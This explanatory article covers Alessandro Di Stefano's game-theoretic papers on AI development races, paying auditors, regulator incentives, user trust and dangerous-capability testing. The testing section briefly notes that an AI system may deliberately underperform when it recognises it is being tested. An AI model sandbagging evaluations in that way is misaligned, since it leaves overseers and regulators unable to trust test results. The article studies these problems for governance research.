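# Alessandro Di Stefano on incentives, punishment and regulation in AI development races

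## Di Stefano's papers and the race model they build on

Alessandro Di Stefano is an associate professor of computer science at Teesside University in Middlesbrough, England. He and a changing group of co-authors use mathematical models to work out when companies building AI will do their safety work, and when the bodies that check those companies will do their job. The models come from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players, who need not be fully rational, copy those who do better. Much of this work treats AI development as a race in which developers (companies or teams building AI) compete for a prize that goes to whoever finishes first. Developers can finish sooner by skipping safety work.

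Di Stefano studied networks before he worked on AI governance. According to Teesside University, he trained as a telecommunications engineer at the University of Catania and completed a doctorate in systems engineering there in 2015, with a thesis titled "Evolutionary Dynamics of Social Behaviours on Multilayer Networks". A multilayer network links the same people in several ways, for instance as colleagues and as friends. His papers from those years deal with human cooperation, epidemics and the timing of meals. After research posts in Catania, London and Cambridge, he moved to Teesside, where The Anh Han was already modelling AI races. Di Stefano lists Paolo Bova, the first author of their paper on auditors, among the doctoral students he supervises or co-supervises.

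His papers on AI governance, in the order in which they first appeared, are:

- Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, compare ways of paying private auditors to catch unsafe developers. Di Stefano is second of three authors. The journal version followed in April 2024, and a 2023 conference paper, *A tale of two Regulatory Markets*, covers neighbouring ground.
- Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2026), in *Trust AI regulation?*, bring in users who decide whether to trust an AI system. A preprint came out in March 2024. Di Stefano is fourth of eleven authors, in alphabetical order.
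- Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2026), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add the media. On the 2025 preprint Di Stefano is seventh of eighteen, again alphabetically. A companion piece, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), puts language models in the players' seats.
- Da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, in the September 2025 preprint *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, look at the media alone. Di Stefano is ninth of eighteen.
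- Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model whether users go on checking a system they have adopted. Di Stefano is one of three equal last authors out of 24.

These papers all have several authors, and an alphabetical list doesn't show who did what. Any position they share is therefore an inference from the papers and should not be read as Di Stefano's personal policy view.

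The race model predates all of Di Stefano's papers. Han built it with Luís Moniz Pereira and Francisco Santos in Lisbon and Tom Lenaerts in Brussels. The same four then wrote the papers on reward and punishment and on voluntary commitments, and a fifth colleague, Theodor Cimpeanu, led the work on networks. Di Stefano did not co-author any of this work.

### How evolutionary game theory works

Han's *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) traces the field to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to explain how animals fight. Biologists treat a player's payoff as its number of offspring. In models of firms, payoff stands for success, and strategies spread because less successful players imitate more successful ones.

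Take a population of 100 developers, each with a fixed strategy such as "always do the safety work". They meet in pairs, and each collects an average payoff that depends on its own strategy and on the mix of strategies around it. Every so often one developer compares itself with another picked at random and may switch to the other's strategy. The probability of switching is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

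where the gap is the other's payoff minus one's own and β measures how closely players attend to payoffs. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At β = 0.1, a value Han's group often uses, a gap of 10 points makes copying about 73% likely. Mistakes remain possible, since a developer will sometimes copy a rival who is doing worse.

If developers only imitated each other, they would all end up playing the same strategy. So the modellers let a developer occasionally try a strategy at random, which they call a mutation. If mutations are rare, each new strategy either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next one arrives. A new strategy with the same payoff as the existing one takes over with probability 1 in 100, and one with a higher payoff has better odds. These probabilities determine how much of the time, over the very long run, the population spends in each uniform state.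 When a paper using the rare-mutation version reports that unsafe play has a frequency of 90%, it means that the population spends 90% of the time with every developer playing unsafe, not that 90 firms in 100 are unsafe at any given moment.

When there are two strategies, copying in a large population tends to select the *risk-dominant* one, meaning the one that earns more against an opponent equally likely to play either. A shortcut for finding it is to add up what each strategy earns against itself and against the other, then pick the one with the larger sum.

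### The race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) models the race as a game that two developers play over many rounds. In each round, a developer plays safe or unsafe. Safe play costs a small amount c and moves the developer forward at speed 1. Unsafe play costs nothing and moves it forward at speed s, the speed advantage, which is greater than 1. Each round, the developers also split a modest market income b in proportion to their speeds.

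The first developer to finish wins a large prize B, and developers who tie share it. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish, while an unsafe one needs only W/s. In the later papers W is an average, because the race ends at random. But a developer who always plays unsafe also has a probability p_r, the disaster risk, of losing everything it has gained. One who plays unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

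In the standard numerical example B is 10,000 and W is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per round, while b is 4 and c is 1. The small sums hardly matter, and one can drop them and count payoffs per round in units of B/W:

| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| A safe developer earns | 1/2 | 0 |
| An unsafe developer earns | (1 − p_r) × s | (1 − p_r) × s/2 |

Two safe developers tie and share the prize. A safe developer facing an unsafe one gets nothing. The unsafe developer wins the whole prize in fewer rounds, which multiplies its payoff per round by s, and keeps the prize with probability 1 − p_r.

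Two thresholds follow. Developers do better all safe than all unsafe when 1/2 is larger than (1 − p_r) × s/2, which rearranges to

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Copying selects safety when safe play is risk-dominant, that is, when 1/2 + 0 is larger than (1 − p_r) × (s + s/2). This gives

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The second bar is always higher than the first. Between them lies what Han and his co-authors call the dilemma zone, where developers would jointly gain from safety but copying leads them to skip it. (Some of the papers write p for 1 − p_r, the chance of escaping disaster. The signs then flip, to p < 1/s and p < 1/(3s).)

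If skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), the dilemma zone runs from a disaster risk of 0.33 to one of 0.78. At p_r = 0.6, developers earn 0.5 each if all are safe and 0.3 each if all are unsafe. But a single unsafe developer among safe ones earns 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, more than its neighbours, so they start to copy it. The risk-dominance sums are 0.5 for safe play and 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 for unsafe play, so everyone ends up unsafe and earning 0.3 instead of 0.5. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later gave human players the same 1.5-fold speed advantage in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

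At the upper end of the zone, where the risk is above 0.67, a lone corner-cutter earns less than the safe developers around it, so developers in a safe group are no longer tempted to cut corners. But a safe developer among unsafe ones still earns nothing, which is enough to keep unsafe play risk-dominant until the risk reaches 0.78.

Above the zone, copying leads developers to play safe without intervention. Below it, where p_r is less than 1 − 1/s, copying leads them to play unsafe, which also gives them the highest total payoff. Han and colleagues call this lower region the innovation zone. It is the source of their worry about over-regulation, by which they mean slowing developers down where the modelled total payoff would be higher if they took the risk. For example, at p_r = 0.1 and s = 1.5, each developer's payoff is about 0.68 if all play unsafe and 0.5 if all play safe.

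That result depends on counting payoffs per round, which makes finishing early valuable in itself. If payoffs were counted per race, two unsafe developers would share the same prize as two safe ones but risk losing it, so safety would be jointly better at any level of risk. The innovation zone exists because the model treats delay as a loss. We would need evidence from outside the model to judge whether a few months' delay in a new AI product is nearly that large a loss to society. The total also covers only the developers' own payoffs. Han and colleagues checked a version in which the racers share the damage from a disaster, and the thresholds for a large prize stayed the same, but this doesn't account for harm to bystanders.

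They also tested a conditional strategy, in which a developer plays safe in the first round and then copies the other developer's previous move. This makes no difference to the thresholds, although such reciprocity is known to promote cooperation in ordinary repeated games. The unsafe developer gains a lead in the first round, and since both then move at the same speed, that lead decides who takes the prize. Adding more developers makes it more likely that at least one cuts corners and wins, so the dilemma zone expands upward to cover the region where developers previously chose safety without intervention.

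All of this holds when the prize is close enough to outweigh everything else. If the race is very long (a million rounds in their example), the prize is worth almost nothing per round, so the steady market income matters more and the chance of being found out in any one round becomes the main deterrent to unsafe play. The dilemma then reverses, and copying can make developers more cautious than is good for them as a group. Han and colleagues conclude that a policymaker needs to know the time-scale of the race before deciding what to regulate. This is difficult because estimates of that time-scale vary widely.

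### Rewarding safe developers or punishing unsafe ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) looked for ways out of the dilemma zone in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, published in a journal in 2021. The model has no government, and the incentives come from rival developers. A safe developer can punish a rival that played unsafe in the previous round by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. It can also reward a safe rival by speeding it up, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. Either way, the developer that acts loses some of its own speed.

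Punishment works even when it slows the punisher as much as the developer it punishes. If each loses at least s in speed, both stop and nobody wins. This makes unsafe play worthless against punishers, and the whole dilemma zone closes. Milder punishment closes part of it. For a long race with a large prize, the payoffs in the paper imply that copying favours punishers over unsafe developers once p_r exceeds roughly 1 − 1/(3s − 2k), where k is the speed each side loses. With s = 1.5, punishment with k = 1 lowers this threshold from 0.78 to 0.6.

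Punishment leads to over-regulation, in the sense above, when it slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little. If a punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1.0 from an unsafe rival, it continues at 0.7 while the rival continues at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race outright. Its strategy then spreads even where the disaster risk is low and the developers would have earned more by taking that risk.

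Rewards work differently because the developers who give them do badly. A safe developer that accepts help without returning any beats its helper to the prize, so rewarders always lose ground to ordinary safe developers and stay rare. They can displace unsafe developers for a while before safe ones replace them. In the dilemma zone, this helps only if the speed rewarders give is larger than the speed they give up. In the low-risk zone, where unsafe development has the highest payoff, rewards do no harm because safe developers replace the rewarders and are then replaced by unsafe ones.

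Within the dilemma zone, punishment suppressed unsafe play at least as well as reward did, except where rewarding slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient a lot. In one such case, the rewarder gives up 1.5 of its speed to add 3.0 to its partner's. Two developers rewarding each other would then move at speed 2.5, faster than an unsafe developer at 1.5, so it is not surprising that safety wins. When both strategies were available, punishers drove out rewarders and the results looked like those for punishment alone.

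Han and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from this result. They prefer rewards while a technology's risk is unknown, and sanctions where high risk can be identified early, as with new aircraft or medical products. The reasoning is sound within the model, but it applies less easily to a government choosing between grants and fines, because a government does not fall behind in the race by using either. *Both eyes open* comes closer to that situation by placing paid auditors between the government and the developers.

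### Voluntary commitments

A regulator who wanted to punish unsafe play only inside the dilemma zone would have to know p_r and s in advance, and nobody knows them for a new technology. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021, journal publication 2022). Before the race, two developers may pledge to play safe. The pledge binds only if both make it, and only those who break it are punished, either by the partner they cheated or by an outside institution. A developer that declines to pledge can take risks openly without penalty.

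In their simulations, this produced roughly the right behaviour in every zone. At low risk, developers that refused the pledge and played unsafe came to dominate, so the over-regulation disappeared. At intermediate risk, developers that pledged, kept their word and punished cheats won out. At high risk, safe play prevailed without pledges.

Developers can opt out of the scheme, but it still works in the dilemma zone because those who commit play safe only with others who commit. They play unsafe against anyone who refuses, so refusing brings no advantage over them. The scheme therefore depends on a threat to race, and a firm that stayed safe whatever its rivals did would give up that threat. It also needs effective penalties, because some developers took the pledge and cheated where punishment was inefficient.

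### Unequal networks

In the models described so far, every developer competes with every other on equal terms. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed developers on networks, where each one races against and copies only its neighbours. On a regular grid, where all developers have the same number of neighbours, the results barely changed. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, unsafe play became much rarer over a large part of the dilemma zone but did not vanish.

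The authors then fixed some developers as permanently safe, starting with the best connected. When the prize was near, fixing a few hubs as safe moved much of the population towards safety in the dilemma zone and reduced risk-taking comparatively little in the low-risk zone. In very long races the effect was too strong, because one permanently safe developer in the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where risk-taking would have produced a higher payoff.

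This finding depends on hubs earning more because they run more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the benefit of the unequal network almost disappeared. A handful of large firms is easier for a regulator to supervise than a whole industry, but the case for concentrating on the best-connected firms holds only if their extra connections bring them more profit.

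*Shake on It*, which Di Stefano lists as a 2022 conference paper, is about commitments and coordination in networks of technology firms. Coordination involves less conflict than the race, because firms choosing which technology to adopt can gain from agreeing in advance who does what. A Teesside thesis that Han supervised, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Technology Adoption Coordination and the Application of Commitment* (2023), found that commitments improved coordination and overall payoffs, and that the shape of the network made little difference. The network's shape did matter in the race simulations, which is a reason not to assume that a lesson about hubs in one game applies to the other.

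The second line of work is about where to spend a limited budget. *Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness* (2022), which Di Stefano co-wrote and which appeared in a journal in February 2023, uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. An outside decision-maker pays to encourage fair offers while trying to spend as little as possible. Di Stefano and his co-authors set the high and low offers at 0.6 and 0.1 of the sum, roughly the conditions under which fair offers are rarest, and found that unequal networks made the task simpler and cheaper. Hubs were again the reason, but here the decision-maker could use their influence to save money by requiring a lower standard of fairness. The networks also tended to polarise, and the researchers suggest that a decision-maker could exploit this to spread fair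 behaviour at lower cost.

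## How auditors should be paid

In a race, a developer that does its safety work risks losing to one that doesn't, so someone has to check them all. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, of the University of Toronto, proposed a market for this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They doubted that governments had the money or technical staff to do the job themselves, and they thought self-regulation left too much power with companies that have a conflict of interest. In their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these regulators but can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on how strict they are, because any that misses the government's target can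 lose its licence. The government then has perhaps 5 or 10 private regulators to supervise instead of 1,000 companies.

Hadfield and Clark restated the proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), and legislatures have since considered it. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a Connecticut law passed in spring 2026 lets the state approve up to five private verifiers in a pilot, and a bill in the US House of Representatives would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. A similar bill in California failed.

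The audits that give direct evidence of how an AI system behaves are the most expensive, and developers may prefer to pay for a lenient auditor. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han therefore ask what a government would have to pay to sustain good auditing. They also presented the findings in a three-page conference abstract, *A Tale of Two Regulatory Markets*.

### Bounties and vigilant incentives

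The model has 50 auditors and 50 developers. Auditors move first and decide whether to invest in quality. A good auditor catches an unsafe developer with probability 0.6, and a poor one never does. Developers see which kind of auditor they have and then race each other. They can always play safe, always play unsafe, or play safe only under a good auditor.

A good auditor can change the outcome of the race. In the earlier example from the dilemma zone, with a disaster risk of 0.6 and a speed advantage of 1.5, the risk-dominance sums without an auditor were 0.5 for safe play and 0.9 for unsafe play. With a good auditor, the sum for safe play rises to 0.9, because a safe developer now has a chance of beating a rival that the auditor has caught and slowed down. The sum for unsafe play falls below 0.7, so copying now favors safe play.

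But quality costs money. Before any government payment, a good auditor makes −1 and a poor one makes 0. The government can't tell them apart in advance, and a flat payment to both leaves poor auditing just as attractive as before. Bova and his co-authors compare two conditional payments, each worth g per developer audited:

- A bounty incentive pays the auditor only when it catches an unsafe developer. (The journal version calls this an "adversarial incentive".)
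- A vigilant incentive pays every auditor, and the government takes the money back if the auditor missed unsafe behaviour.

With g = 1.2, auditors earn the following:

| Developers play | Good auditor, bounty | Poor auditor, bounty | Good auditor, vigilant | Poor auditor, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

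The choice between a bounty and a vigilant incentive depends on the developers who adapt to their auditor. They play safe whenever the auditor is good, so under a bounty a good auditor catches nobody, collects nothing and loses 1. Under the vigilant incentive, it keeps the payment of 1.2 and makes 0.2. A poor auditor earns 0 under either scheme, because its clients are unsafe and it catches none of them, so it earns no bounty and has to return the vigilant payment.

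The general condition follows from the same comparison. Write r_h and r_l for the profits of good and poor auditors before any incentive, and p_l for the detection rate of a poor auditor. Against developers who adapt, good auditing pays better under the vigilant incentive when

r_h + g > r_l + g × p_l².

(The square fits an auditor that watches both developers in a race and keeps its payment only if it catches both.) Rearranging gives

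g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²).

With the paper's numbers, g has to be more than 1. If poor auditors caught half of all unsafe developers, g would have to be more than 1.33, because they would then keep the payment a quarter of the time.

For a bounty, the same test is r_h > r_l + g × p_l. The left side has no g because a good auditor has deterred everyone it could have caught. Since r_h is lower than r_l, no bounty passes the test, and if poor auditors catch anyone, a larger bounty makes it harder to pass. A large bounty could work for a while. Against developers who always play unsafe, a good auditor expects to collect 0.6 × g, which covers its costs once g is above 1.67. But developers then learn to play safe around good auditors, who stop collecting bounties.

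Bova and his co-authors also object to bounties on practical grounds. An auditor that earns money only from violations has a reason to exaggerate or invent them, particularly when developers are behaving well. A reputation system that gave top ratings to auditors for exposing unsafe developers would create the same problem. Bova and his co-authors don't extend the criticism to ordinary bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws, because the company volunteers for the scheme and usually isn't punished for the flaws they find. The objection would apply if a regulator started to penalise companies based on those reports.

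The vigilant incentive doesn't make every auditor good, even in the dilemma zone. Suppose all auditors are good and developers play safe only for that reason. Developers who always play safe do equally well, so the population can drift towards them. A poor auditor then keeps the full 1.2 without paying for quality, so poor auditing spreads, and then unsafe development returns. Recovery is slow because a good auditor earns −0.57 when facing developers who always play unsafe. Auditors have little reason to improve until developers drift back towards adapting to auditors.

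The journal version also tests a mixture of the two payments. Giving 20% of the money as bounties destroyed the auditing market, while giving 10% weakened it only slightly. The arithmetic suggests that the 20% mixture failed because it left too little for the vigilant payment, rather than because bounties are harmful in themselves. Taking 20% from a budget of 1.2 leaves a vigilant payment of 0.96, just below the minimum of 1, whereas taking 10% leaves 1.08. With a somewhat larger budget, the market might well have survived the 20% mixture.

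### How much detection, punishment and pay

The best detection rate in the model is about 0.6. At that rate, auditing leads developers to play safe in roughly the cases where safety would raise their total payoff. For a speed advantage of 1.5, a good auditor lowers the disaster risk at which copying selects safety from 0.78 to about 0.4, near the 0.33 at which safety becomes jointly better. (This figure includes a factor of s that one entry in the paper's payoff table omits.) With a detection rate of 0.9, the same developers would play safe even if the disaster risk were zero, which counts as over-regulation in the model.

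Bova and his co-authors expect flaws in new technology to be hard to find, and they advise governments to encourage as high a detection rate as possible, even if it exceeds 0.6. If the rate turned out to be too high, regulators could punish more lightly. The rate is also hard to estimate, because an auditor that deters unsafe behaviour leaves few incidents by which to judge its skill.

In the main results, punishment slows a caught developer to half the speed of a safe one, so the caught developer can still win the race but probably won't. Harsher punishment would produce a net benefit over a wider range of detection rates, including the lower ones that auditors are more likely to achieve. The argument for half speed is mostly that it is more feasible, since governments rarely manage to shut a powerful company out of its market. The paper cites Microsoft, which lost an antitrust case and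 carried on. Bova and his co-authors would still keep a ban available for truly reckless conduct.

The payment g must exceed the cost of quality, and the expected total payoff jumps once g passes 1. Raising g further produces more good auditors, which reduces unsafe play in the dilemma zone. If g is too high, though, auditors stay good even where they can't deter anyone, and the total payoff falls because they keep catching and slowing developers in low-risk cases.

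How costly this looks depends on which cases the average includes. *Both eyes open* gives equal weight to every speed advantage from 1 to 5 and every disaster risk from 0 to 1. By the race model's thresholds, about 60% of those combinations lie in the low-risk zone and only 27% in the dilemma zone. A government with reason to think it is in the dilemma zone would want to pay more than this average suggests.

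### Auditors or a government regulator

Bova, Di Stefano and Han also consider a government regulator that does the checking itself, with the same detection rate of 0.6. The regulator never lapses into poor auditing, so it removes all unsafe play from the dilemma zone, while private auditors leave some. In the low-risk zone, it keeps catching and slowing developers, and this over-regulation causes a large loss. Private auditors mostly stop investing in quality there, because they can't deter the developers or catch enough of them to keep the payment. The researchers see this tendency to fail as a safeguard against over-regulation.

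The result depends on assuming that the government always pursues high quality, and the history Clark and Hadfield describe gives little support for that. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers' own staff. One federal inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work and reviewed only 9 of them in the 2014 fiscal year. A government regulator that sometimes neglected its job would deter less in the dilemma zone and over-regulate less outside it, so its results would be closer to those of the auditors. The model also leaves out the possibility that a competent regulator could ease off when evidence showed that the risk was low.

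A deeper problem with the safeguard is that auditors may withdraw when the public most needs them, if disasters hurt bystanders as well as developers. Auditors give up when developers are too tempted by speed for the threat of detection to matter. This is a reasonable guide to when the risk is worth taking in the basic model, but that model counts only developers' payoffs.

Bova and his co-authors test this assumption about welfare by adding harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of having new AI capabilities as soon as possible. Auditing then raises welfare over a much wider range of cases, and they say that over-regulation stops being an important concern once such harm is large enough. Higher payments and higher detection rates then become justifiable. The preprint of *Both eyes open* points out that the added harm changes the value of the outcome but not how anyone behaves, since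 neither developers nor auditors bear it. This version seems the better starting point for a technology whose main dangers fall on the public, and it weakens much of the argument for keeping payments low.

Whether auditing is useful depends heavily on guesses about the risk of disaster and how much faster developers can go by skipping safety work. In the paper's hypothetical example about language models, the risk of an AI disaster from widespread misinformation is around 50%, and skipping safety work makes a developer about four times as fast. Auditing would then mainly bring over-regulation, because the dilemma zone doesn't begin until the risk reaches 75%, so in the model a 50% risk is worth taking. If the speed advantage were 1.5, the same risk would fall well inside the dilemma zone and auditing would be useful. Bova and his co-authors also note that if faster development is itself riskier,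 many more cases fall in the dilemma zone.

### Capture, participation and missed failures

Credit rating agencies are the standard cautionary example of private regulators. Clark and Hadfield recount that investors originally paid for bond ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge bond issuers instead. By then, US rules relied on the ratings, and the government barely supervised the agencies. The agencies later gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. Clark and Hadfield blame weak oversight and weak competition, since two agencies dominated the market and financial rules relied on them so heavily that nobody could credibly threaten to remove them.

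AI Frontiers objects to current proposals for AI verifiers on similar grounds, because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. In the auditing model, if developers paid lenient auditors a premium of only 0.3, the profit gap between poor and good auditing would grow from 1 to 1.3, and a vigilant payment of 1.2 would no longer close it. *Both eyes open* acknowledges that the prize for being first could let developers outbid the government, and that captured auditors might be worse than none because they would create a false sense of safety. It doesn't model capture, but it argues that a developer would find it harder to collude with many auditors than with one public regulator, which is plausible only if there really are many.

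The number of developers also matters. When Bova and his co-authors cut it from 50 to 10, behaviour became noisier, fewer auditors were good in the dilemma zone and the vigilant incentive worked less well. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 made no difference, but the model leaves out competition between auditors, so this result offers little reassurance about having few of them. Clark and Hadfield had already warned that two or three developers of a particular kind of AI would probably be too few to support competing regulators.

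Auditing also has to pay well enough to attract good auditors. A good auditor makes 0.2 when developers adapt, and the model assumes that it could earn nothing elsewhere, so any better offer would draw it away. If its clients are always unsafe, it loses money even when it does its job properly, because it still misses some of them and has to return the payment. *Both eyes open* acknowledges that firms may not want a business in which one missed failure can cost so much, and suggests that governments may have to pay auditors to enter the market as well as to do good work.

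A penalty for auditors whose negligence contributes to a disaster could replace some of that spending. In the journal version, a large enough penalty eliminated poor auditing except where the disaster risk was very low. But good auditors might leave if they also had to fear the penalty. AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance for developers. Insurers would likewise risk their own capital on their assessments, and the government would not have to decide which auditors had been negligent.

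The vigilant incentive's most demanding requirement is that the government must find out what auditors missed. The paper's payoffs assume that it always does. If it discovers only a share q of the misses, a poor auditor that catches nobody keeps its payments for the rest, and in the paper's numerical example good auditing requires a payment g greater than 1/q. The payment must be more than 2 if the government discovers half the misses, and more than 10 if it discovers a tenth. If it discovers none, the vigilant incentive is just a flat payment.

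Bova and his co-authors expect governments to learn of failures by monitoring AI incidents. This could work for frequent, visible harms, where an incident exposes a poor auditor soon enough to affect its pay. It is much less convincing for rare catastrophes, because the evidence that an auditor was poor might be the disaster itself. They say that auditors complement government monitoring and can't replace it, so a government still needs considerable expertise of its own. Yet lack of expertise was one of the main reasons for proposing private regulators.

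### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The auditing model reduces an auditor's skill to one number, but in practice an auditor might be good at finding familiar problems and miss nearly all new ones. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled this difference in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, which covers tests of whether an AI system can do harmful things, such as deceive its users or help someone build a weapon.

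They place danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and assume that each test looks for a particular level. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Since the model has no false alarms, the estimate can be too low but never too high. If tests have a constant sensitivity k and the system's true level of danger is y, the probability that the estimate comes out no higher than x is

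exp(−k × (y − x)).

Sensitivity here is a rate per unit of danger, so it can be greater than 1. The average underestimate approaches 1/k as systems become more dangerous.

One example compares two sets of tests that a government could use to learn when a system's danger passes level 5. One set is four times as sensitive as the other. The reported results imply sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, so the tests underestimate the danger by about 0.5 and 2 points on average. If danger rises by one point per step, the more sensitive tests give warning an average of half a step after the crossing. The weaker tests take an average of 1.5 steps when they detect it at all, and when the danger reaches 10, the chance that they have missed it is still just under 10%.

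Tests are more likely to miss a crossing if testers run out of resources for severe dangers. Suppose sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. Beyond the threshold, the weaker tests then have one point at their usual sensitivity of 0.5 and four points at 0.1, so the chance of missing the crossing altogether is exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. For the more sensitive tests it is about 9%. Moving the threshold above level 6, where sensitivity is only 0.1, raises the chance of a miss to over 80% for both.

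Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. If all the effort goes into severe dangers, testers fail to see danger building up and may conclude that the threshold is far away. Bova and colleagues also argue against waiting, because a late start leaves less time to build the tests and less information about where to aim them.

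Competition between laboratories makes a late warning more likely. A developer that wants to release first has a reason to keep testing short, and faster progress leaves less time to design tests for the next system. In the simulation, investment in new tests starts high and falls quickly as capabilities grow. The early tests keep the estimate accurate for a while, and its error even shrinks. Then systems become too advanced for the tests, and the estimate is much too low just past the danger threshold. By that point, the good early record may have persuaded everyone that the danger is well understood. The simulation assumes the fall in investment, so it shows what underfunding would do but not how much competition causes it.

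Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test advanced AI systems, and concluded that they could not readily translate the results into sensitivities for the model. Real tests produce false alarms, and a system may deliberately underperform when it recognises a test. Bova and colleagues do suggest using the model to judge how governments and firms pay for auditing. If the money goes to tests that would reduce neither the underestimate nor the delay, the payment scheme is probably encouraging poor audits. They leave checking real schemes this way to future work.

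## User trust, regulators' reputations and the media

The vigilant incentive depends on the government finding out what its auditors missed. Alalawi and colleagues ask whether users could put similar pressure on regulators by refusing to adopt AI that isn't properly regulated.

Their model has populations of users, developers and regulators, and each game brings together one of each, picked at random. The user adopts an AI system or doesn't, the developer complies with the safety rules or doesn't, and the regulator, which may be a public or private body, enforces the rules or doesn't. The model has no race, so skipping safety work saves a developer money but doesn't help it finish sooner.

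The main numerical example uses these payoffs:

- A user gains 4 from safe AI and 4ε from unsafe AI. If ε is positive, unsafe AI is still worth having. If it is negative, unsafe AI harms the user.
- A developer earns 4 when the user adopts, and safety work costs it c_P = 0.5. An unsafe developer pays a penalty u = 1.5 if the user adopts and the regulator enforces.
- A regulator receives b_R = 4 in funding when the user adopts. Enforcement costs it c_R, and punishing an unsafe developer costs a further v = 0.5.

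### Why regulators have no reason to enforce

Write x for the share of users who adopt and y for the share of developers who comply. A regulator that enforces rather than doing nothing changes its payoff by

−c_R − x(1 − y)v.

The first term is the cost of enforcement. The second is the cost of punishing, which arises only when a user has adopted an unsafe developer's system. Both reduce the payoff, so a regulator never gains by enforcing.

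The funding b_R doesn't appear in the expression because the regulator receives it whenever users adopt, whether or not it has done its job. The penalty u doesn't appear either, because only developers incur it. Increasing the penalty therefore wouldn't give regulators a reason to impose it.

Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers then stop complying, since safety work lowers their payoff by 0.5 and no longer saves them from a penalty. Users then adopt unsafe AI if ε is positive, and nobody adopts AI if it is negative.

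### Rewards for catching unsafe developers

One remedy is for the government to pay the regulator a reward, b_fo, each time it catches an unsafe developer whose system a user has adopted. The gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v).

Suppose enforcement costs 0.5, the reward is 2 and all users adopt. A regulator gains 1 by enforcing if every developer is unsafe, but loses 0.5 if every developer complies, because there is nobody to catch. Regulators therefore lose by enforcing once more than two thirds of developers comply, and developers do better by being unsafe once fewer than a third of regulators enforce. This produces a cycle in which regulators enforce against unsafe developers, developers start to comply, regulators stop enforcing, and developers become unsafe again.

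The equations also give the averages over a full cycle, as long as all users keep adopting. About two thirds of developers comply and one third of regulators enforce. A harsher penalty doesn't raise average compliance, because regulators respond by enforcing less. Doubling u to 3 would halve average enforcement and leave compliance at two thirds. A larger reward does raise compliance, but never to 100%.

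This reward is a bounty, with the same weakness as the bounties in *Both eyes open*. It works somewhat better here because developers, unlike those in the auditing model, don't know which regulator they will face. They adjust only as copying spreads, so regulators can still catch some offenders in the meantime.

Full compliance without enforcement can't last either, because a developer that stops complying saves 0.5 and faces no penalty. (The 2024 preprint lists this state as stable in one case, but its own formula for the developers' incentives contradicts this.)

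The reward also depends on users adopting the systems. In simulations with 100 players in each population, it produced a mix of safe and unsafe development when ε was positive. When ε was negative, trust never developed, because regulators can't earn rewards on systems that nobody uses. In their journal abstract, Alalawi and colleagues claim only that rewards lead to "some level" of safe development and trust, provided that the technology isn't too risky.

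### Conditional trust

The second remedy changes what users do. Under conditional trust, a user adopts AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, which the model assumes to be public and accurate. A regulator that neglects its job now loses its funding as well. Its gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + b_R x + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v),

where x is now the share of users who trust conditionally. If all users do so and all developers comply, this is just b_R − c_R. The table compares the regulator's gain under the different schemes when every user is willing to adopt. The conditional-trust row includes no reward for catching anyone.

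| | c_R = 0.5, developers unsafe | c_R = 0.5, developers safe | c_R = 5, developers unsafe | c_R = 5, developers safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | −1 | −0.5 | −5.5 | −5 |
| Reward of 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −5 |
| Conditional trust | 3 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

When enforcement costs little, a regulator under conditional trust earns 3.5 for enforcing, even when there are no violations to catch. As with the vigilant incentive, the regulator keeps its income unless it fails. Developers then have a reason to comply, because safety work costs 0.5 and avoids a penalty of 1.5. With c_R = 0.5, conditional trust led to safe development and adoption at every reward level tried, whether ε was positive or negative.

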